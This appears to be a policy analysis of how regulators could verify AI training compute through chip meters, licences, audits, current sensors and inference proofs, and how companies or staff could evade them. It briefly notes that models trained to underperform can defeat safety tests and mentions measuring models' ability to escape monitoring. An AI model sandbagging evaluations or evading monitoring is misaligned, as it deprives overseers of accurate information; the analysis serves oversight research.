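A domestic regime could use hardware to measure operations, attest to the size of a training run, or stop chips whose licence has lapsed. Each function builds on the one before, and a government could adopt the simpler ones without the rest.

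Metering could begin with counters that chips already have. Nvidia's H100 tracks operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic between chips, according to a RAND study that Ansari cites. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a way to use clock speed and a single counter of activity in the chip's matrix-multiplication units to estimate the share of peak performance across a whole fleet, without changing anyone's software. That share is the least certain term in an outsider's estimate of training compute from chip-hours, so a reliable reading could settle cases near the threshold. For regulatory use, the chip would sign the reading with a secret key built in by the manufacturer, so that a recipient could tell which chip produced the reading and whether anyone had altered it.

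Adding up these readings gives a total for the fleet, but the law asks about a model. Thousands of chips exchange results during a training run, and the same chips do other work before and after. The method that Petrie and Aarne propose therefore attaches the count to the data:

1. Each chip restarts with its memory cleared, and its guarantee processor (the second processor in the flexHEG design) opens a session with a count of zero.
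2. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a log of every chip whose work could have influenced that data, with the number of operations each has performed.
3. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. For a chip already in the log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
4. When the finished model leaves the cluster, the processor adds up the entries and signs a certificate.

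Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose that chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's operations, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, the total is the correct 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the log for a cluster of a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data such chips normally exchange.

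Data from outside the cluster is harder to handle, because it could contain the results of earlier training that the log would not include. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for such data, or that the system could delay its use. If each workload had a limit of 10^26 FLOP and outside data had to wait three months, they calculate that a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP through successive workloads. A three-month wait would inconvenience developers with legitimate uses for fresh data, so many would probably prefer the auditor, and the automatic count would then still depend partly on human checks.

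The certificate need not give the exact number of operations used in training. In the 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues describe how the processor could reduce a detailed record to a statement that a model with a certain digital fingerprint took fewer than Y operations to train. But a certificate for one model is no evidence that the company has not trained another. To rule that out, the regulator would need a complete record of how every chip in the fleet was used.

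Licensing goes further by making the chip's operation depend on permission. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a design in which the regulator signs a small licence file for each chip. The file contains a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip verifies the signature, checks that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and adds the allowance to its meter. If the allowance runs out before a new licence arrives, the chip halts. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would need an allowance of about 1.2 × 10^16 cycles for 90 days of continuous use. In a RAND version that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip slows to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping.

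An allowance of cycles limits how long a chip can run, whatever it is working on, so it doesn't by itself limit the size of a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body set quotas in FLOP instead. It also warns of forged licences, so a regulator would have to guard its signing keys carefully.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a developer send auditors a verified account of what its chips have done, and that its licence be renewed only if the account shows it followed the rules. Today, a company that stalls can carry on until the government completes an investigation, but under licensing its chips would stop unless the government renewed their licence.

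A licence may be a slow way to enforce a new rule. If it lasts three months, a company can ignore the rule for up to three months, long enough to finish a large training run. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but give operators more work. For a rule that requires approval before a run, the interlock in the flexHEG design would work better, because it blocks any instruction the guarantee processor has not permitted. The processor could stop chips from combining their results once the total computation would exceed a limit, and trusted developers could hold licences for a higher limit. This is the clearest case of hardware doing something auditors cannot, because it would stop the run at the moment it broke the rule.

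### Three designs

Ansari distinguishes three ways of building a meter into a chip. They differ in how well they resist tampering and in what a regulator would learn from them.

| | Many small security blocks | Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Adapted performance counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Thousands of small circuits across the chip each require a valid licence | A second processor observes and can block data and instructions entering or leaving the chip | Existing counters report their readings, with signatures added |
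| What the regulator learns | How much use it has authorised for each chip | Signed claims about a model, such as an upper limit on its training compute | Operations, memory use and network traffic for each chip |
| What it does not learn | What the chip worked on | Anything the approved claims leave out | Which model the operations went into |
| Main weakness | Little room in each block for protection against attack | One component to defeat, plus problems of cooling and maintenance | Firmware can reach the counters |

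*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes making attacks harder by building thousands of security blocks into a chip. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that this estimate is too low once engineers add protection against physical attacks. A more basic objection for domestic regulation is that the blocks would give a regulator a lot of control over chips but little information about them, while current laws mostly require information.

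A guarantee processor would provide the most information. It is the only one of the three that could directly expose the developer in Petrie and Aarne's example, because it links operations to the model they produced. It is also the hardest to build. The enclosure has to release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip and still let technicians replace failed parts. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own. Ansari considers the total loss of performance an open question, since everything that enters or leaves the chip would pass through this one component.

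Some of these demands are lower for domestic regulation. If the aim is only to verify what a company did, Petrie and Aarne say, the enclosure needs to show afterwards that somebody opened it, but does not need to destroy the chip. That works where inspectors can visit, as they can within one country given the right statute. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years. An enclosure that disables the chip becomes necessary when the hardware also has to enforce limits on future use against an owner who no longer cares about detection.

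Adapted counters are the cheapest option and, in Ansari's judgement, the weakest against a determined opponent. In the example of the mislabelled data centre, accurate counters would show that the fleet had performed 2.1 × 10^26 operations, but not how many went into one model. Network traffic readings would give some indication of that, because chips that train a model together exchange a lot of data. The counters would be more conclusive for a company with less compute. If its whole fleet's counters totalled 8 × 10^25 operations since the company was founded, and it had not rented other compute or built on another developer's model, none of its models could have crossed the threshold.

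### What a count leaves open

Most of the duties in current law, such as following a risk framework and reporting serious incidents, do not involve measuring compute. A compute meter can show that these duties apply to a model, but not that the company's risk assessment was competent or that its staff acted on the result.

FlexHEG's supporters would reply that, besides counting, a programmable processor could confirm that a developer ran a required safety test during training and record the score. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, include such verified tests among the possible uses. But they also call it a very difficult open problem to design tests that still work when somebody has trained a model to underperform on them. In that case, the hardware would certify a score that means little. People would still have to choose good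 tests and interpret the results.

Rules about purpose, such as the limits on automated AI research in New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0, face a similar problem, because research and customer service can use much the same arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne hope that a guarantee processor could eventually recognise whether a workload involves training, reinforcement learning or long chains of reasoning. That would still not show who benefits from the work. They also estimate that just exploring the more sophisticated checks would take ten or more person-years.

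The need to resolve false alarms also weakens the claim that hardware would make up for a lack of skilled regulators. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that automatic classification can flag lawful work by mistake, and that a company may not want to reveal the work to clear itself. An official would have to decide such disputes, and would need to understand the classifier to do it well. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running on the company's premises could review the logs without sending them anywhere. That is more practical now than when they published the idea in April 2025, but an ordinary auditor could use the same model without any new hardware.

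### How close the technology is

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. It rates on-chip metering, flexHEG's verified claims and hardware off-switches as requiring research and development, which it defines as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Of the two forms of licensing it covers, a legal duty to report or register is deployable now, while a licence that the chip enforces still needs research.

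In his ratings for domestic regulation, too, the strongest fits are mostly tools that are available now or soon. He rates FlexHEG's verified claims and remote attestation through cryptographic licences as applicable with caveats. He does not recommend off-switches or remote disablement for domestic rules, although he includes off-switches in his plans for treaties and remote disablement in his plans for bilateral agreements.

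Ansari rates only one form of attestation as a strong fit, in which a protected area of the processor certifies what the processor is running. The H100 already has such an area, but he found that Nvidia's implementation did not yet support workloads across several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

Hardware mechanisms would take years to develop and deploy. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for deployment. If work began at the start of 2027, the mechanism would be in enough chips between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Petrie and Aarne reach a broadly similar range using a different method. They allow 1 to 4 years to change all the leading chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older generation to stop being useful at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer begins serious work.

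Progress so far gives little reason to expect the faster end of these ranges. The hope in the 2024 memo was for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. A project accompanying the report of the same month was building a proof of concept from standard components for less than $5,000 per unit, without trying to meet the full security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention an early device based on power measurements. But when Ansari reviewed the field, nobody had fabricated the enclosed processor or the security blocks as designed, or tested them against physical attack.

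Other work from 2026 has not closed the gap. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that current commercial chips have no trustworthy or tamper-evident way to monitor their use, and explores timing and memory measurements as a substitute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that full governance by chip is unavailable for most hardware. In *WarpGuard* (July 2026), Lindenmeier, Orenbach and colleagues were still working towards a joint proof of what a main processor and its accelerator had executed, which they said no existing method provided. They were working on safety-critical embedded systems, which differ greatly from training clusters.

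Several of the newer experiments do not modify the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses current sensors on a real Nvidia H200. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose taps on a data centre's network cables, and a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. A domestic regulator could have devices like these well before a redesigned chip is available.

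### Chips already in the racks

Mechanisms built into new chips do not cover the chips companies already own. In their analysis of international agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect monitoring of known facilities to work well, but only if the rules exclude older chips without built-in security or if devices outside the chip can cover them. They say it is an open question whether such devices can cover every case.

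The usual reply is that the stock of AI compute has grown so quickly that old chips soon make up a small part of it. Petrie and Aarne cite the research group Epoch AI's finding that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips doubled about every ten months. At that rate, the chips in use today would provide only 8% of the total after three years. If growth slows, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge it might, that share would fall more slowly.

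However, old chips can still reach a fixed threshold, no matter how small their share of the total. A cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, and it will still do so in 2030. Gradual replacement works for a rule about the most advanced models, because training them will need more compute than old chips can supply in a reasonable time. It works less well for the thresholds in current statutes, unless legislators raise them or companies scrap their old equipment.

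Petrie and Aarne also discuss ways to upgrade existing chips. An operator could replace the network card that connects a chip to the rest of the cluster with one that contains a guarantee processor. Amazon already fits its own network cards in some Nvidia systems, so the swap is at least physically possible. Alternatively, the manufacturer could issue new firmware for small processors already on the chip. If integration is easy, either method might be ready in 2 to 4 years. Both would be less secure than a mechanism planned from the start.

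New firmware would generally need the chip maker's signature. An American regulator has an advantage here because Congress could require Nvidia, an American company, to help. A government with authority over both the chip maker and the operator can introduce a mechanism faster than one that has to negotiate for it, so the argument from jurisdiction supports hardware mechanisms to some extent, as well as audits.

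A domestic regulator could also manage for some years with meters on only some chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 old chips without trustworthy meters and 200,000 new ones that have them and are twice as fast. The old chips provide a fifth of the company's compute, and auditors could concentrate on those. The auditors would still have to account for the old chips fairly carefully, because those chips alone could cross the threshold in a month.

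### Counters for cooperative companies

Many leading experts on these mechanisms take an intermediate view of whether domestic regulation needs them. Ansari recommends adapted counters for the near term, where providers cooperate, and enclosed processors for treaties. Petrie and Aarne say that trusted intermediaries such as cloud providers could verify how domestic companies use their chips. They add that software backed by existing processors' security features may be good enough, since a major effort to defeat it could be hard to hide within one country. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) say that flexHEG's most distinctive advantages are in international governance.

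The proposal's designers make significant concessions here, but they do not conclude that legal powers are enough. Even the modest version adds a technical measurement that no current law requires.

The claim about insiders concerns companies that do not cooperate, and a counter that works only if the operator does not tamper with it seems to help least where the regulator needs it most. But a company's board and compliance staff may want to obey the law while an ambitious research team underreports what it is doing. If the counters send signed readings to people outside that team, the team would have to interfere with firmware on thousands of chips as well as mislabel its jobs. It would probably need help from colleagues who run the data centre, and a legislature could make the tampering an offence in its own right, whatever the team was trying to hide.

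Adapted counters offer little protection when a company's leaders direct the concealment and its data-centre staff go along with it, because the people who control the firmware are part of the scheme. An enclosed processor might offer more protection, once somebody has built one that withstands attack.

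## How accurately auditors can account for a company's chips

Chips with trustworthy meters are years away, so for now auditors have to start with a company's own records of what its chips did. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published the most detailed plan so far for making those records reliable enough for outsiders to use. Companies would regularly report how much compute went to each kind of work, and an outside auditor would check these reports, which the plan calls verified compute allocation disclosures.

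Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every rule for slowing AI development needs verified disclosures of how companies use their compute, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. He says the auditor must confirm that the compute it can see did the work the company claims, and that the company is using no other compute.

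Good logs help a lot with the first task but hardly at all with the second, which requires purchase records, cloud invoices and visits to data centres. Renting makes the second task harder, because a list of the chips in a company's own buildings could miss much of its capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the group estimates the compute of five leading developers, distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns because some developers rent most of theirs. Cloud providers do, however, keep their own count of what they rent out.

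### From job logs to a disclosure

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out the procedure in four steps, beginning with a database of all the compute a company uses. Each entry gives the chip-hours, chip type and time. For a research job, the company also records the job's owner, the code and datasets it used, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. If an AI agent launched the job, the entry links to that agent. For a customer's request, the company records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange is later used in training. It also keeps the transcript, unless it has agreed to store none of the customer's data.

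In the second step, the company converts its chips to a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, and classifies the jobs using AI classifiers and human reviewers. The main distinction is between "capabilities" work and everything else. Capabilities work includes experiments to improve algorithms, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of models that supports these. Research that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The company also estimates how much of its fleet was idle, for instance as spares or in racks that had not yet started up.

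The result is a short table of shares. Dean and Larsen's example describes a hypothetical company under no restrictions. The version on the group's blog, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also shows how the same company might look after moving compute away from capabilities work.

| Use of compute | No restrictions | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
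| Serving customers, with the exchanges later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Counting the exchanges that feed into training, capabilities work takes 66% of the fleet in the first case and 20% in the second.

In the third step, the company publishes these shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with an explanation of its method, the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. It also briefly describes perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, picked at random, with chances proportional to their compute. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel with penalties for false statements. They suggest starting with the risk framework that California's SB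 53 already requires, and moving as soon as possible to financial reports or a statute with serious penalties. In the last step, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

The disclosure also has to state how the company converted its chips into a common unit. Suppose a company has 500,000 H100s serving customers and 200,000 newer chips doing research. If it counts each new chip as 2.5 H100s, research takes 50% of its compute. If it counts each as 2, research takes 44%. Either ratio might be defensible, since a new chip can be much faster at arithmetic and only somewhat faster at moving data, so two honest accountants using the same logs could differ by nearly six percentage points.

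Companies can already do part of this accounting. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included a snapshot of how the company divides its compute and announced that outside evaluators working inside the company would monitor such figures. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders can verify now or in the near future. It remains unclear how exact the verification can be when a company would gain from a wrong answer.

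### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version of their procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under heavy pressure to cheat. Executives might deceive the auditor, or employees might conspire without their leaders' knowledge. A report can also become misleading without anyone lying, as staff gradually arrange their work to suit the measure. Among these unintended distortions, Dean and Larsen worry most about capabilities work that ends up in the wrong category and work done on compute outside the company's account. They recommend that companies state explicitly that they do neither. They also expect the duty to disclose to prompt a lot of internal checking, since a chief executive and board who sign such a report will want to be sure it is true.

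Larsen and Dean argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure. This is their estimate for a system that nobody has built yet, so it isn't comparable to an error rate measured in real audits. They say that they published quickly because of the urgency and are "not very confident in any given detail".

Since the disclosures divide up a company's whole fleet, the figure most naturally means that up to 6% of total compute could be in the wrong category or missing from the account. If it instead meant 6% of each reported share, the true value of a reported 15% would lie between about 14% and 16%. That much stronger claim would be surprising, given how many borderline cases the authors expect when sorting research.

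On the first reading, the damage depends on how strict the rule is. Larsen and Dean discuss a 15% cap on capabilities work, which they roughly estimate would delay an "intelligence explosion", a burst of progress driven by AI systems doing AI research, by a year if it began in January 2027. A company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, or 40% more than the law allows. Even with that large violation, the rule would achieve most of the intended cut, because their example company started at 66%. Its capabilities compute would fall by 68% at a true share of 21%, compared with 77% at 15%.

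Audits with this much error are less useful for enforcing tighter caps. The earlier plan by Lifland and colleagues left companies only 5% for private research and training, which is less than the estimated error.

### One run in a fleet of a million chips

The largest developers' fleets have become so big that the share of a fleet auditors can account for is a poor guide to whether they can account for a single training run. A fleet of one million H100-equivalents supplies 8.76 billion chip-hours a year. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 0.8% of the year's supply, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 0.08%.

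An error of 6% comes to 526 million chip-hours a year, enough for seven runs at the American states' threshold of 10^26 or 75 at the European threshold of 10^25. In a fleet this size, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could finish a run at the higher threshold in 48 days and one at the lower threshold in under five. To rule out a single undeclared run from the yearly accounts alone, auditors would need to be accurate to within 0.8% at the higher threshold and 0.08% at the lower one. Differences over chip conversion could easily exceed both figures.

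Smaller companies are easier to clear. If a company has fewer than about 132,000 H100-equivalents, 6% of its yearly compute is too little for a run of 10^26 FLOP. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the limit is about 13,000. The accounts are therefore less informative about the largest companies, the main targets of these laws, than about companies on the edge of the frontier.

The 6% is the share of compute that could be recorded in the wrong category, not the chance of missing a run. Thousands of small experiments, each in a slightly doubtful category, can add up to 6% without any hidden model. A large training run, by contrast, is a single project that ties thousands of chips together for weeks, uses a huge dataset, and needs engineers to restart it when it fails. It then produces a model, which the company presumably wants to use. An auditor can look for any of these signs without accounting for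 all of the company's compute.

Suppose a company puts an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP in the category of non-capabilities research, which takes 11% of the fleet in Larsen and Dean's second example, and spreads the run over a whole year, never using more than 0.8% of the fleet. The run makes up about 7% of the compute in its category. If an auditor picks 30 projects at random from that category, in proportion to their compute, the chance of picking the run at least once is 89%. With a new sample every two weeks, the auditor is almost certain to pick it within the first month or two. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the chance is only about 20% per sample, but it rises above 99% over the 26 samples in a year.

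An auditor who samples the right project still has to recognise it. A paragraph written by the company would probably not be enough. The auditor would need to read the code, look at the data and speak to the project's owner, which requires both access and skill. The sample also covers only projects in the log, so it can't detect compute that the company left out of its account. Still, a company that hid a run in its own records would have to get a false description past an auditor repeatedly.

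### When frontier models fall below the threshold

All this assumes that the threshold is in the right place. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the figures include the later stages of training, so the low totals are not the result of leaving those stages out.

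Because of the word "most", the statement is compatible with the largest Claude models having used more than 10^26, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN. If they did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under the state laws. But those laws' definition of a frontier model excludes any model below the threshold, however capable.

Nesov's reply also shows how inaccurate an outsider's estimate of training compute can be. He had guessed from hardware and prices that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, the equivalent of some 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he roughly halved his hardware estimate and concluded that several of these models were probably under 10^26. Although he is a careful estimator, his first guess for those models was probably at least three times too high. An auditor with the job logs could have determined the figure in a day.

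Part of his difficulty is deciding what counts as an operation. Chips can work with numbers in shorter or longer formats, and they handle short ones faster. According to Nesov, halving the length usually doubles the speed on older chips and increases it 4.4-fold on Nvidia's Rubin chips. At twice the speed, a developer would reach 10^26 operations in about 35 million chip-hours instead of 69 million. So the legal total can depend on the number format, which has little to do with how capable the model becomes. Even if a chip counted operations exactly, the regulator would still have to decide whether a short operation should count as much as a long one.

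Anthropic's disclosure weakens both sides' claims about enforcement, because better measurement does not help if the threshold in the statute is wrong. A signed certificate that a model took 9 × 10^25 operations would be accurate, but it would release the developer from duties that the legislature probably meant to impose. An auditor with perfect records would reach the same result. According to IT之家, McCandlish went further and claimed that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules.

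The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. Anthropic described 10^26 operations as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Most leading models would probably be well above the lower threshold, so there would be fewer disputes about borderline totals. But an undeclared run at that threshold would use a tenth of the compute of one at the old threshold, so it would be harder to find. That would strengthen the case for some kind of measuring equipment, though only for rules that require the regulator to find hidden runs.

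Regulators could also stop relying on compute alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives an example from Anthropic's data, in which three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. Kaplan would rather measure what finished models can do, how well they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models is already done by AI. Evaluators with access to the company could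 provide all of these measurements, none of which would come from a meter on a chip.

### Classifiers, current sensors and proofs

Several tools could make an audit more accurate than one based on a company's logs, without requiring redesigned chips, but most are at an early stage. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for verifying a treaty are not ready to deploy. A domestic auditor can use less developed tools, because they would supplement logs and interviews instead of replacing them.

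Workload classifiers, which infer the type of job from records such as power draw and network traffic, are the closest to everyday use. They are 95% accurate in cooperative conditions, but most of their flags could still be false at a large company. Suppose a company declares that 10,000 jobs are not training, but 100 of them are. A classifier that is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job would flag 95 of the 100, along with 495 of the 9,900 correctly declared jobs, so about five out of six flags would be false. The classifier could not decide cases by itself, but it would still save investigators a lot of effort, since they could work through 590 flags, especially if they took the largest jobs first.

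The classifiers in Dean and Larsen's plan have a harder task, because they must determine from code, data and transcripts whether a job advances capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit that this category has no crisp definition, but argue that the exact line matters little as long as a company cannot use the permitted work to advance its capabilities much. This seems right for a cap that aims to slow progress in general, but an inexact line gives a company plenty of room to dispute a regulator's accusation that it broke the rule. Transcripts are also missing for customers whose data the company is not allowed to store, so the classifiers have less evidence for that part of the fleet.

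#### Measuring current outside the chip

An auditor can also compare the log with a physical measurement. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Tom Kimpson placed a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that senses current without touching the circuit, around the supply of a single chip. He recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training a model or running one (inference). He then fitted a statistical model to only the permitted work, which here was idling and inference, and anything that did not resemble it raised an alarm. With this design, the inspector does not have to guess in advance what a violation will look like.

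The system flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip but far too many for a fleet. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is also very uncertain, since a single alarm in that time is compatible with a true average anywhere from one every hour and a half to one every two weeks. A regulator could filter out many of the false alarms by ignoring isolated ones, because a real training run would keep thousands of chips in alarm together for days, which random errors are unlikely to do.

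Auditors also would not need a sensor on every chip. Suppose a company declares that 500,000 of its chips serve customers, but 8,000 of them are secretly working on a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP. Sensors on 200 randomly chosen chips would have a 96% chance of covering at least one of the 8,000. This assumes that the company either does not know which chips have sensors or cannot move its work off them, which is fairly hard to ensure in a building the company runs. Allowing unannounced inspections would make it easier.

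The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. An incomplete recording is easy to notice because it sets off constant alarms. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the system was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. But if the operator trains a model while the inspector is making the recording, the system learns to treat training as normal and can later fail to raise an alarm when it happens again. Someone trustworthy therefore has to supervise the recording, which would be difficult in a hostile country but is routine for a regulator with the right to enter the building.

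A more basic limit is that training is legal, so a sensor that detects it is useful where a company has promised not to train, for example during a pause or in a data centre that it has declared as serving customers only. The sensor would work well for the mislabelled data centre in Petrie and Aarne's example. In a research cluster, where people train models every day, the auditor would learn nothing new from an alarm, and the sensor would not show how many operations went into a model. Much of reinforcement learning also consists of a model producing answers, which presumably looks a lot like serving customers when measured at the power cable.

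#### Proving which model answered

Cryptographic proofs let a company prove that it did what it was supposed to do. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's parameters. It can then attach to each answer a proof that the committed model produced that answer. The proof discloses nothing about the parameters, so the provider keeps its trade secrets.

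Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) gives the measurements in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Preparing the commitment takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. One H100 then produces proofs at about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model was much slower to produce, taking 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

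Producing a proof still takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load that Anthropic tested. A company that uses 51% of its fleet to serve customers would need about 37 more fleets of the same size to prove every answer. Spot checks are more realistic. If an auditor demanded proofs for one answer in 1,000, chosen after the company had given its answers, the extra work would equal about 7% of the compute used to serve customers. At one in 10,000, it would be under 1%.

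Constantin mentions that regulators could use such proofs to check that a provider's chips serve approved models. That is useful for some rules. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares a cap on capabilities research with a rule that companies may only use models that have reached a certain age to do AI research. To enforce the second rule, the auditor needs to know which model handled each internal job, and a proof of inference shows this for the jobs the auditor can see.

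The proofs are much less help for a compute threshold. They do not show how many operations it took to train the model or what other chips were doing at the time. An auditor could use them indirectly, by confirming a sample of the answers behind the claimed inference and then estimating how many chip-hours the total should have taken. That would at least make it harder for a company to pass off training as inference. The mathematics also needs more work before regulators could use it as a tool. Pogorelec notes that the system exists as a paper, a machine-checked protocol and a running program, and that its makers do not promise that all three match.

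### How much precision each rule needs

A law that requires reports on large models demands the least of auditors. The model is usually public, so the auditor only has to establish its total compute, which the company's records can normally show unless the model is close to the reporting threshold. Models that a company keeps to itself are harder, because the auditor first has to discover them, and an account of a large fleet that is accurate to 6% cannot rule them out. But late discovery is acceptable under a reporting law, so the auditor has months to sample projects, compare logs and question staff.

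A rule that requires approval before a training run can tolerate much less accounting error. Lifland says that restricting training requires the auditor to be sure that none is happening on unverified compute. In a fleet of a million chips, the estimated error could hide an unapproved run of 10^26 FLOP every 48 days. More frequent accounts would not solve this if they repeated the same error. The accounts would have to be accurate to a fraction of one percent, which seems out of reach given the disputes over chip conversion and classification alone. The regulator would do better to look directly for large groups of chips working together, using inspectors, sensors on power supplies and monitoring of network traffic. Measuring equipment adds the most to legal powers here, though it can be outside the chip as long as the aim is to detect a run. The case for control features in the chip becomes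 strong only if the law has to stop a run within hours, because detection may not be enough for that.

A cap on the share of compute used for one kind of work requires a different sort of precision, because the total matters rather than any single run. An error of 6 percentage points is tolerable when the cap is 15% or 20%, but far too large when it is 5%. A legislature that wants to keep the true share below 15% could set the legal limit at 9%, though this would ban some research it would have been happy to allow.

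Meters on a company's chips would improve the count of chip-hours behind such a cap, but most of the error probably comes from elsewhere. The two weaknesses that most worry Dean and Larsen concern the purpose of the work and compute left out of the company's account. Meters cannot show what an experiment is for. They could help with missing compute only if the chips outside the account also had meters and reported to the same regulator, which would require a national system covering cloud providers and every other large owner of AI chips.

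## Whether insiders would report violations and penalties would deter them

An audit error of 6% could hide several training runs a year at the biggest companies, but the engineers who ran them would know about them. How well a government can manage without hardware mechanisms therefore depends partly on whether those engineers would report them, and on whether a company stands to lose more from exposure than it gains from the violation.

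### Who deceives whom

Insider evasion takes two forms. A company's leaders may deceive the regulator by understating a training run or secretly exceeding a cap, telling only the staff whose help they need. Staff may also deceive their leaders. For example, a research team that wants faster results might record its training as customer service, and the chief executive would then unknowingly sign a false report.

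When a company's leaders are responsible for a violation, the regulator has to subpoena people or companies they do not control, such as a former employee or a cloud provider. Staff also need a protected way to contact the government directly, because a complaint to the company's hotline may reach the people it accuses.

When staff are responsible for a violation, the company's leaders are the regulator's best allies, because they can read any log or message without a subpoena and dismiss anyone who lied. The useful legal powers are those that make leaders look for violations, such as a duty to sign the compute report, an outside audit or an internal channel for complaints. A fine on the company works only indirectly in these cases, by giving the board a reason to pay for better checks.

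Deterrence then depends heavily on whether the law accepts ignorance as an excuse. The EU AI Act allows fines for violations that a company commits "intentionally or negligently", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so a company that failed to check its own staff could still be fined. California's SB 53 excuses a false statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Leaders whose staff misled them might therefore escape a penalty for the statement, though the law has no such exception for failing to publish a required document.

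Outsiders can't always tell whether a company's leaders ordered an evasion or employees acted on their own. Leaders who ordered one can blame a few engineers, as Volkswagen did at first over its emissions cheating, and leaders who only suspect one may prefer not to ask about it.

### Protection for AI staff

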